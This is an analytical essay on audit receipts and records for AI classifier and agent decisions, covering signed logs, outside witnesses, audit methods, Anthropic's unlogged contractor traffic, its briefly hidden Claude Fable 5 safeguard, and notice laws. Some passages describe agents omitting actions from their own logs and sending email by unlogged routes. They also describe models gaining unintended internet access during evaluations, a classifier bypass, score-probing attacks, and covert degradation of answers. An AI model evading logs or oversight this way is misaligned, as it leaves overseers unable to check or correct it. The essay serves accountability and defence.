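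A checker can also retrieve the old policies, run the recorded action against them and see whether the decision is the same. This should work well for fixed rules. If a rule depends on a classifier's score, the check would presumably reuse the recorded score, so it would not reveal an error in the score. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results.

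### What a receipt for a classification decision should hold

The formats for tool calls have no dedicated fields for a classifier's category or score. Kamimura's format comes closest to what a chat assistant needs. The draft's sample refusal lists a category for intimate images made without consent, a score of 0.94 and a brief reason, and the matching attempt record names the policy "content-safety-v2".

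The table lists what a receipt for a classification decision should hold. Entries marked "Reviewer's questions" are not fields in any of these designs, but a reviewer would need them to find the people a faulty rule affected.

| Field | What a reviewer uses it for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request reference | Matching a complaint to its receipt | Kamimura (required); Farley (optional, a hash that may not be unique) |
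| Classifier version | Finding decisions by a faulty classifier | Reviewer's questions |
| Policy version | Finding decisions under a faulty policy | Gomes Marques and Kaul and colleagues (required); Farley and Kamimura (optional) |
| Category | Seeing how the rule sorted the request | Kamimura (optional, refusals only) |
| Score | Finding decisions near the threshold | Kamimura (optional, refusals only) |
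| Threshold | Seeing why the score led to this result | Reviewer's questions |
| Action taken | Separating answers, refusals and transfers to another model | Farley and Kamimura (required, but with no value for a transfer) |
| Reason code | Grouping decisions with the same cause | Gomes Marques (required for refusals); Farley (optional) |
| Human override | Separating a person's decision from the rule's | Kamimura (optional, refusals only) |
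| Time | Placing the decision before or after a release | Farley, Gomes Marques and Kamimura (required) |
| Link to a later correction | Seeing whether the operator has already put the decision right | Reviewer's questions |

The classifier needs its own version because the written policy's version may not reflect a change to the trained weights, as with Open Policy Agent's logs. A single digest would be enough only if the files it covers include a hash of the weights.

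Kamimura's format has a score field for refusals but not for generated answers. Suppose an operator raises a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and later discovers that the change let dangerous requests through. A reviewer would need to find the permitted requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, but the standard fields would not identify them. The format allows extra fields, so an operator could record the score for every outcome.

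Transfers to another model are also hard to see. For the protein question in the first section, Kamimura's standard fields would record a successful answer. The attempt record can name a model, but the system writes that record before the safety check, so the model named might well be the one the user originally chose. The receipt should name the model that answered.

Scores and thresholds need care because programming languages can format the same decimal number differently, which would change the hash. Gomes Marques prohibits ordinary decimal numbers in any hashed data. An operator following that rule would store a score of 0.94 as text.

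Kamimura's override field records only whether a human reviewer was involved. Someone checking the record later would also want to know the rule's original verdict and what the reviewer changed. Without the original verdict, a mistake that the reviewer corrected could look like a correct result from the classifier.

The operator cannot add a correction to a signed receipt without invalidating the signature, so it has to issue a new receipt that points back to the old one. Gomes Marques defines such a pointer, but only for records in which a company accepts a known risk. Someone who holds only the original receipt would not know about the correction, so the operator also needs an index from old receipts to new ones. The operator could also add a flag showing whether it had safely stored the record before acting.

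### The standing of the drafts

No one has to use any of these formats. AgentBound is a research proposal. The designs by Farley, Gomes Marques, B and Kamimura are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. All four drafts are individual submissions meant to be informational, so they would not become binding standards even if the IETF published them.

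Competing proposals keep appearing. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) describes another signed format, which ties a decision to the evidence behind it. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on a possible working group, lists a data model for records among the work still needed. The auditing architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz was still an individual draft in September 2026.

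Farley lists eleven software implementations, but only seven sign receipts, and all seven come from Farley's own company, ScopeBlind. The others include a standalone checker and a Microsoft toolkit that reads receipts. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the refusal format, and no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a set of its records as evidence.

### What a signature proves

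A valid signature shows which key holder signed a record, but not whether the record is true. An operator could apply one policy and sign a receipt naming another. An operator could also sign an accurate record of a bad decision. Kamimura notes that recording a refusal does not show that the refusal was correct.

The same limit applies to the evidence field. Suppose an operator writes in a refund receipt that a bank confirmed the customer's identity. The operator's signature does not show that the bank did so. Farley lets a checker count the claim as independent only if the bank signed it with a key that the operator does not control, and the checker obtained the bank's public key separately. Even then, the operator could attach the same signed statement to a different refund, so the checker must confirm that it concerns the right customer and is recent enough.

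An operator might leave each entry unsigned until a customer asks for it. B notes that a signature added then shows what the database contains on that day, which may differ from what the operator originally decided.

A signed permission also doesn't show that the decision came before the action, because the operator could pay the refund first and sign afterwards. B suggests making the refund tool require a single-use code that the decision point creates with each permission. If the payment record includes the code, the payment cannot have come first. The code also needs an expiry time, or the agent could use an old permission after circumstances had changed.

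Even a receipt signed at the right moment restrains the operator only if someone else has a copy. The operator holds the private key, so it can alter a receipt and sign it again as easily as it can recompute a hash chain. But if the customer kept the original, the two signed versions will contradict each other.

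## The view that someone other than the operator must hold records

A customer can keep a copy of a receipt only if the operator issued one. If the operator's software never recorded a decision, the customer has no receipt to compare with the log, and checking the log's signatures won't reveal the omission because they are all genuine. Some researchers therefore want a second party, such as a bank, a mail server or the user's own software, to keep a record that the operator cannot edit.

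### How a shortened log passes every check

Shaw's refund example showed that a hash chain can still verify after losing its newest entries. Signatures and serial numbers do not reveal the loss either. If someone deletes the last two of five signed entries, the three remaining signatures are still valid and the numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap.

An operator can guard against this by regularly giving an outside party a checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries and the newest hash. A customer who holds the number 5 and $h_5$ will see that a chain of three entries is too short. But a checkpoint cannot protect entries newer than itself, so with hourly checkpoints, up to an hour of decisions could still disappear. A checkpoint also cannot reveal a decision that never entered the log, because the operator's software would compute both the hashes and the checkpoint from the same incomplete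 log, and they would match.

A checker has to compare the log with another record to find a decision that nobody logged. If the payment company's statement lists four refunds and the assistant's log lists three, a refund is missing from the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

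### What an auditor needs before opening the records

Zhao's main subject is the claims that operators make about their agents, such as "every action is logged". An auditor can check a claim like this only if four things are settled in advance:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
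- the rule for reaching a verdict.

An operator who claims "our agent is safe" has settled none of these. "Our biology classifier checks every conversation" is more specific, but it still omits the classifier's version, the dates, the products covered and the records that would prove it. Zhao adapts the method from accountants, who check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence before they accept some kinds of work. Settling these details beforehand also makes it harder for an operator to narrow the claim after an unfavorable record turns up.

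The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show a genuine action within its scope that broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and if each of those actions complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Auditors need to take extra care when the alleged violation is an absence, such as a missing approval. They can call the approval missing only if the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

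### One claim about e-mails and five sets of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and e-mails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that all e-mails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the e-mail goes out. The firm's authorisation server issues this grant, a permission that must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

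The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out e-mails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Three records could settle whether it is true: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway that every external e-mail must pass through. The gateway computes each attachment's hash itself rather than relying on the agent.

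In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent write to any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

In State B, the auditor checks one e-mail against all three logs. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment hash match in all three logs, so this e-mail complied. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match all the other deliveries in the same way.

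In State C, the agent sent an attachment to press@example.net after a user account confirmed it in the chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it. P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the only evidence of approval is an entry that the agent's own software wrote, so this single e-mail contradicts the claim. The verdict does not settle whether the user wanted to send the e-mail, and they may well have.

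In state D, the agent's log contains no grant for an e-mail. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot determine whether the e-mail complied. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

In State E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three e-mails, but the gateway's record lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the fourth e-mail was the newest, the chain could have lost its last entry and would still verify. To tell which happened, the auditor needs another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

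Zhao made up all of these records for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits, so it is unknown how often auditors would end up with "undecidable" in practice. With patchy logs, it could be most of the time.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao draws three conditions for supporting a claim from the example, and proves that each is necessary under certain assumptions. The proofs compare two possible histories that leave the same records. In one, the agent sends e-mails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees *a* and *b* either way. The claim is true in one history and false in the other, so an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

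Under the coverage condition, a verdict of "supported" is safe only if any breach of the policy would change some record outside the agent's control. The authorisation condition requires independent records showing that a person approved the details that matter, such as the specific recipient and attachment. Finally, the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because signatures and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries can't reveal an e-mail that the agent never logged.

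A claim that every e-mail in a month had a grant is much easier to contradict than to support. If the grant log is complete, one e-mail without a grant contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires evidence about every e-mail that month.

Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records but never invent them. Zhao also assumes that independent writers keep accurate records that the team can't tamper with, and that an approval recorded for an account comes from the account's owner. Real systems can break all of these assumptions. For example, an approval given with a stolen password would still be recorded as valid. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since the gateway's log supports the claim only if no e-mail can bypass the gateway.

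These logs are also independent only in a limited sense, because the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway log. This arrangement protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but a customer who suspects the whole firm would want at least one record from outside it.

### Conversations that the classifiers never saw

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap of this kind. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

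The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A check of the classifiers' log for altered entries would have found nothing wrong, because the entries in it could all have been genuine. A search for decisions by a faulty classifier version would also have missed these conversations, because no version had made a decision about them.

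Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people on these platforms had written in the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but its reliability depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

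Anthropic also corrected its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open. That report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to low. It also now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shares that worry and points to another problem that went unnoticed. In an evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company found out only through a later large-scale review. Having a record is of little use until someone reads it.

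Outsiders know about the contractor gap because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but has not done so.

According to a report in August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could use a file without leaving the expected entry in the customer's audit log. A company that searched the log to find out who had seen a confidential file could have found no sign that Copilot had used it. To notice the missing entry, the company would have needed a separate record of what the assistant had read.

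### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every party involved in an agent's action should record its own part in it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

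The user's software would record the original request and any approvals. Each agent would record its actions and what it delegated to the next one. The airline would record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agents reported sending. These records would share an identifier that travels with the request, so an auditor could put them in order. If the booking agency's agent received "cheap" and passed on "business class", the records kept by the parties before and after it would show the change.

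Another type of record covers changes in permission. For instance, an agent that could only read a calendar might get the user's approval to write to it. An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. This matters for rollback, because an action that looks forbidden today may have been permitted when the agent took it.

A separate auditing service signs the records and registers them in a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check. The agent's software could also supply attestation, which is evidence of what program was running and how it was configured. For a classification decision, that might include which classifier was loaded. Attestation helps establish whether a record is authentic, and registration shows that the record existed by a certain time.

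The design allows one organisation to fill several roles, so an operator could store its own agent's audit records. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the operator than an external store would. They also note that the architecture doesn't prevent a service from refusing to record what happened, or all the parties from colluding to produce records that are consistent but false.

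Engineers have not yet agreed to turn this into a standard. In May 2026 Kühlewind requested an IETF session on the work, and on 6 July the IETF declined, giving no reason in the public entry. A message quoted in the May mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) had pointed to considerable overlap with existing groups, including those working on software identity and on the OAuth standard for permissions. In early December the architecture still had no working group.

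### Receipts signed by the receiving service

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) describes a protocol called Sello that relies on a single outside witness for each action, the service that the agent calls. In the refund example, the payment company signs the receipt with its own key, so an operator with full control of the agent still cannot forge one. Farley's receipts instead come from a program between the agent and its tools, and the operator may well run that program itself.

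The receipt is for the agent's owner, the person or business that the agent works for. It passes through these steps:

1. The agent calls the service and presents a signed token that proves its permission. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and the result (success, error or denied).
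4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public log.
5. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

Putting the encryption key inside the signed token prevents a dishonest agent from substituting a key of its own and redirecting the receipts.

The public log also helps with stolen signing keys, because a thief who backdates a forged receipt cannot change when the log accepted it. After a service reports that its key was stolen, checkers reject every receipt logged from then on and keep those logged earlier. Forgeries logged between the theft and the report would still pass.

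Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and fills 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated log, so the figures exclude the time it takes to send a receipt over the internet. A service could send receipts in the background without delaying its answer to the agent.

Checking receipts does not show whether any are missing. If a log holds twenty receipts for a token and the log's keeper returns only ten, all ten pass every check. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or use several independent logs so that one dishonest keeper cannot hide a receipt. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the first version of Sello does not provide for this.

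A bigger drawback for someone investigating a faulty rule is that the receipt has no standard field for the operator's policy version. The payment company knows that a refund of 450 dollars went through, but not which rule let the agent ask for it. To find the rule, a reviewer would have to match the company's receipt with the operator's own decision receipt. The input hashes on the two receipts could link them, but only if both parties compute the hashes the same way. If the operator's receipt is missing, the company's receipt still proves that the refund happened.

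### Costs, privacy and refusals

Operators who prefer to keep their own records can object that half a millisecond of computing is the smallest part of the burden. Every bank, shop and mail provider would have to change its software, manage signing keys and answer questions about old receipts, mostly for the benefit of other companies' customers. Figuera concedes that services have no inherent reason to do this, and put adoption of Sello in 2026 at zero. Zhao's approach takes less work because it uses records that a mail gateway already keeps, and a company could start with those.

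Outside records also spread personal information. The shared identifier that lets an auditor follow a flight booking would let others follow the same user across services. Using a different identifier for each service would protect the user better but make the records harder to link. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing only hashes of conversations in public logs, but even a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. In Sello, the contents are encrypted, but anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. An observer could therefore notice that one agent keeps calling a particular clinic.

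The main objection for classification rules is that an outside service can record only the requests that reach it. If the policy decision point refuses the refund, the payment company never receives the request and signs nothing. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted without calling any participating service. The "denied" result in a Sello receipt means that the service refused the request, not that the operator did. Similarly, when a classifier sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, the whole decision took place inside Anthropic's systems.

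Users see some of these decisions and could keep their own records of them. Under the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the user's software would record prompts, answers and refusals. A user could then prove a wrongful refusal even if the operator had lost its own entry, though the user's copy would not show which rule led to the refusal unless the operator disclosed it. This arrangement is weaker when the operator also supplies the app that keeps the record. It helps least with false negatives, which users have no reason to report.

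For decisions that never leave the operator's systems, a count may be the most practical second record. The system that receives requests can count them independently of the classifier and send the daily total to an outside party, which compares it with the number of decisions in the audit log. The operator doesn't have to share names or message text. At the average rate over those eleven months, the contractor platforms would have made the two numbers differ by roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, unless the internal-use flag had also switched off the counter.

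## The view that the affected person must be told and given a reason

On this view, a person should be notified of any decision that goes against them, with a reason and a way to object. Someone who doesn't know that their request triggered a rule has no reason to complain, so the operator never hears from the people best placed to notice its mistake. Comparing daily totals can reveal missing log entries, but it doesn't inform the people affected by the decisions.

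Users can see when an assistant refuses, but it is harder for them to notice when it answers less well than it could, because they will probably blame the model or their own question. Anthropic released a safeguard that worked this way in June 2026 and abandoned it the next day.

### Three visible safeguards and one hidden one

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with new classifiers for four areas. Three of them were visible to users. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it would send to the older Opus 4.8 any requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and requests aimed at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It said it would tell users every time, and expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

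The fourth area was the development of frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities, but did not list it in the launch post. In the original passage, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic warned that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, without switching to another model.

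In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes the three methods Anthropic named for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained weights to change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It would affect a much larger share of those organisations' own requests, around 30% if they sent an average amount of traffic. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

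Anyone who read page 13 could learn that the rule existed, but nobody could find out whether it had weakened a particular answer.

### The mistakes that users could report

Users soon found mistakes in the visible safeguards. Besides the protein question, the technology site Noqta reported that the single word "Hello" had triggered a fallback for the researcher Mike Famulare, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had seen the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* adds that Famulare, who works on disease modelling, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so other text that the tool sent with the greeting may have triggered the fallback.

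A small test on the site seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the blocking of all 15 high-school biology questions is very unlikely to be.

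All these people knew that something had happened because Anthropic told them. A user whom the hidden safeguard mistakenly affected could have reported only a disappointing answer. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic does not describe such failures in the version it launched, but a user who encountered one could easily have taken it for an ordinary bug.

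### The reversal and what people saw afterwards

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology or cybersecurity. By 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card to match. On 12 June it suspended the whole model because of unrelated US export controls, and it brought the model back on 1 July.

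Anthropic's own apps now show a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that answered. On the API, which other companies use to build on Claude, the default is a refusal with a short explanation and a category, which for this safeguard is "frontier_llm". A company that has turned on automatic fallback instead gets an answer marked with both models' names and the category that caused the switch.

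These arrangements leave some refusals unexplained, because Anthropic returns neither a category nor an explanation when a refusal fits no named category. When the API does give a reason, it goes to the company that built the assistant rather than to the user. If that company's software shows only "Something went wrong", the user doesn't learn why the request was refused.

Visible switches between models still caused problems for evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered. Its chart shows fallbacks in 100% of cases on ProgramBench, a programming test. To address this, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool now records which model produced each answer, as the institute's *Fallbacks* explains.

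### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic's stated reason was partly to spare innocent users. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It wrote that "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", and that this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose a rival laboratory asks for help with a training system and gets a notice that its request was blocked. It rewords the request until no notice appears, learning from each attempt whether that wording is blocked. To withstand this, the operator has to block a much wider range of requests than it wants to stop, including harmless ones. Without a notice, the rival can't easily tell when it has got through, so the operator can block a narrower range.

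Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers show this drawback in practice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although they are probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that stops their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had found that several weaker models could do everything the bypass had got Fable 5 to do, so the new classifier gave users more false positives and little extra safety.

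EU law accepts a similar argument in one narrow case. Under the Digital Services Act, websites must normally tell users about restrictions on their posts, but not when the posts are deceptive commercial content spread in high volume, where a notice would mostly help the spammer.

### What the critics answered

According to Goldman, critics felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Understanding AI quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who went further and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

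One reason to tell the affected person is that a hidden mistake does more harm than a visible one. A student wrongly blocked by the visible safeguard can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. If the hidden safeguard weakens the answer instead, the student may spend a week building on bad code. An academic testing the model could publish the weakened version's score as the real model's. The hidden safeguard also creates doubt well beyond 0.03% of traffic, since anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning can wonder whether Anthropic made it poor on purpose.

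The claim of very few false positives is also hard to check. Operators can test a hidden classifier on sample requests they have labelled themselves, but they can't learn from complaints about cases their labellers never imagined, such as "Hello".

Secrecy probably works less well against the well-funded laboratories it is aimed at than against students, who are much less likely to notice the safeguard. A laboratory can run the code it gets, compare it with another model's and see that Fable 5 does oddly badly on one subject. That takes longer than reading a notice, so hiding the safeguard does slow probing.

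Several critics objected to the rule itself as well as to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, and Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. A notice gives researchers actual refusals to argue about, but it doesn't settle whether the rule should exist.

### False positives since June

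Anthropic has since started charging for biology refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The same charge applies to refusals for frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because Anthropic measured the fewest false positives in these three categories as of September 2026.

The safeguard that Anthropic once hid is now visible and, by the company's own measurements, among its most accurate. This weakens the claim that a visible safeguard must misfire often. Reaching that accuracy may have taken the extra months of work that Anthropic predicted, and the company has not shown how many rival developers get past the safeguard.

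The other categories have mostly improved. Biology fallbacks fell sharply with the August update, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60% with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but also that the safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

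Fewer fallbacks don't necessarily mean fewer errors, because a looser classifier also misses more of what it should catch. Not every measure has improved, either. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, a gap of 3.7 points. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) puts the gap for the 5.1 versions at 5.1 points and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two tests may have used different settings, but their results are no evidence that programmers were interrupted less.

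Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps the cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do beneficial work in those fields to apply for Mythos instead. The published figures don't include the share of flagged requests that were harmless, which someone with a wrongly blocked question would most like to know.

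### Legal notices that already work as receipts

Some laws already require companies to explain adverse decisions to the people concerned. The most detailed is Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to hosting services (companies that store users' content, such as social networks). A host that removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments or suspends an account must give the user a "statement of reasons" by the time the restriction begins. The Act's preamble counts "shadow banning", in which a site hides someone's posts without their knowledge, as a restriction of visibility. An AI assistant's use of a safeguard without the user's knowledge closely resembles this practice.

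The table sets the items in a statement of reasons beside what Anthropic shows for a flagged request.

| Required by Article 17 | Anthropic's notice for a flagged request |
|---|---|
| The measure taken and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Names the refusal or the switch of model, but gives no duration |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Does not identify the text that triggered the classifier |
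| Any use of automated means | The help page explains that classifiers check every request |
| For illegal content, the legal ground and why it applies | Normally not relevant, since Anthropic relies on its own rules |
| For a breach of the terms of service, the term and why it applies | A category and one sentence, without the specific term |
| Ways to seek redress, including internal complaints, out-of-court settlement and the courts | A feedback button, with no promise of an individual reply |

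The second row matters most for an assistant. If a sentence in an attached file causes a block and the user sees only the category "cyber", they may reword a harmless question five times and still be blocked.

Larger online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. Researchers can search the database for patterns that no single user could see, and platforms can't quietly edit the Commission's copy.

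An assistant's ordinary refusal probably falls outside Article 17, because a refused prompt is a request for an answer, not stored content that the operator has restricted. The article could apply if the operator also hosts content that users publish, such as shared conversations, and takes some of it down.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers more kinds of company but fewer kinds of decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a company's purely automated decisions about them, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check found their credit too poor.

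The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complicated formula or describing every step would not. An assistant might explain its decision by saying "we would have approved your refund if the order had been less than 30 days old".

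The court also ruled that a company can't withhold part of the explanation simply because it considers it a trade secret. The company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

The protein question would not qualify, because being sent to a slightly weaker model is hardly a significant effect. An assistant's rejection of a loan or job application probably would qualify if there was no real human involvement. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court treated producing a credit score as itself a decision where another company relied heavily on the score. Buying a classifier from another company might therefore not exempt an operator from the rule.

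The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for a wider "digital omnibus" would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts and let companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access. It would keep the right to meaningful information. The EU AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

In the United States, the strictest such duty concerns credit. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must normally notify them within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and either give the specific main reasons or tell them how to request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low isn't enough. By that standard, "this request was declined because it could enable cyber harm" would be a poor reason, because it gives the category but not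 what in the request put it there.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to explain the right to a free copy and to dispute errors. The applicant can then ask the agency to correct a wrong entry. Lenders must also keep the application and the notice for 25 months in most consumer cases, so the two can be compared later. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2025 proposal to revise Regulation B dealt with discrimination rules rather than these notices. These duties apply to an assistant only when a lender uses it to make credit decisions.

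### What a user should see and what only an auditor should

The affected person needs enough information to recognise a mistake and object to it, while an auditor needs enough to find its cause. The argument about probing helps to separate the two. Suppose a rule blocks requests that score above 0.7, and an attacker's request scores 0.95. If the notice includes the score, the attacker can change one phrase at a time and watch the score fall to 0.88, then 0.79, then 0.69. Without the score, the attacker learns only that the first three versions failed.

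American lenders have to disclose a credit score they used to turn someone down. This does little damage because the usual way to raise a credit score is to pay one's debts, which is what the lender wants. But an attacker can lower a classifier's score by rewording a request without changing their aim.

A reasonable division of the receipt would look like this:

| Part of the receipt | Affected person | Auditor |
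|---|---|---|
| Time and request reference | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome, and the model that answered | Yes | Yes |
| Category and reason | In plain words | Also the internal reason code |
| What triggered the rule | The source, such as "an attached file" | The exact passage |
| Policy version | The number or digest, as a label | Also the policy itself |
| Score and threshold | No | Yes |
| Other people's data | No | Only if the review needs it |
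| How to object | Yes | Also any objection and its outcome |

The affected person should be told the policy version even if the operator keeps the policy itself secret. Two users with the same complaint can then check whether the same version was applied to both of them, and if version 12 is later announced to be faulty, users who were judged under it would know that their cases are affected. An attacker would learn from the version number only that the rule had changed.

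A notice to an affected third party has to be shorter. If a rule wrongly blocks an e-mail that a tenant's assistant was sending to a landlord, the landlord may need to know that a message didn't arrive, but should not see what the tenant wrote to the assistant.

An operator could give the person one reason and the auditor another. The optional Merkle root in Farley's receipt format would help prevent this, because the auditor gets all the fields and can check that they produce the root in the person's copy. Each field's hash includes a random value, called a salt, because otherwise an attacker could hash every score from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

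A notice of this kind won't uncover a false negative, because the people a dangerous answer might harm don't know the conversation took place.

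## Whether a decision must wait until its record is saved

When nobody reports a dangerous answer, a reviewer can find it only if the assistant's record of it survived. If the assistant answers before saving the record, a crash can leave the user with an answer that has no record. If it saves first, every answer takes longer, and a storage failure stops the service. Engineers disagree about which is worse, and the right choice may differ between a 450-dollar refund and a question about protein.

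### From memory to disk

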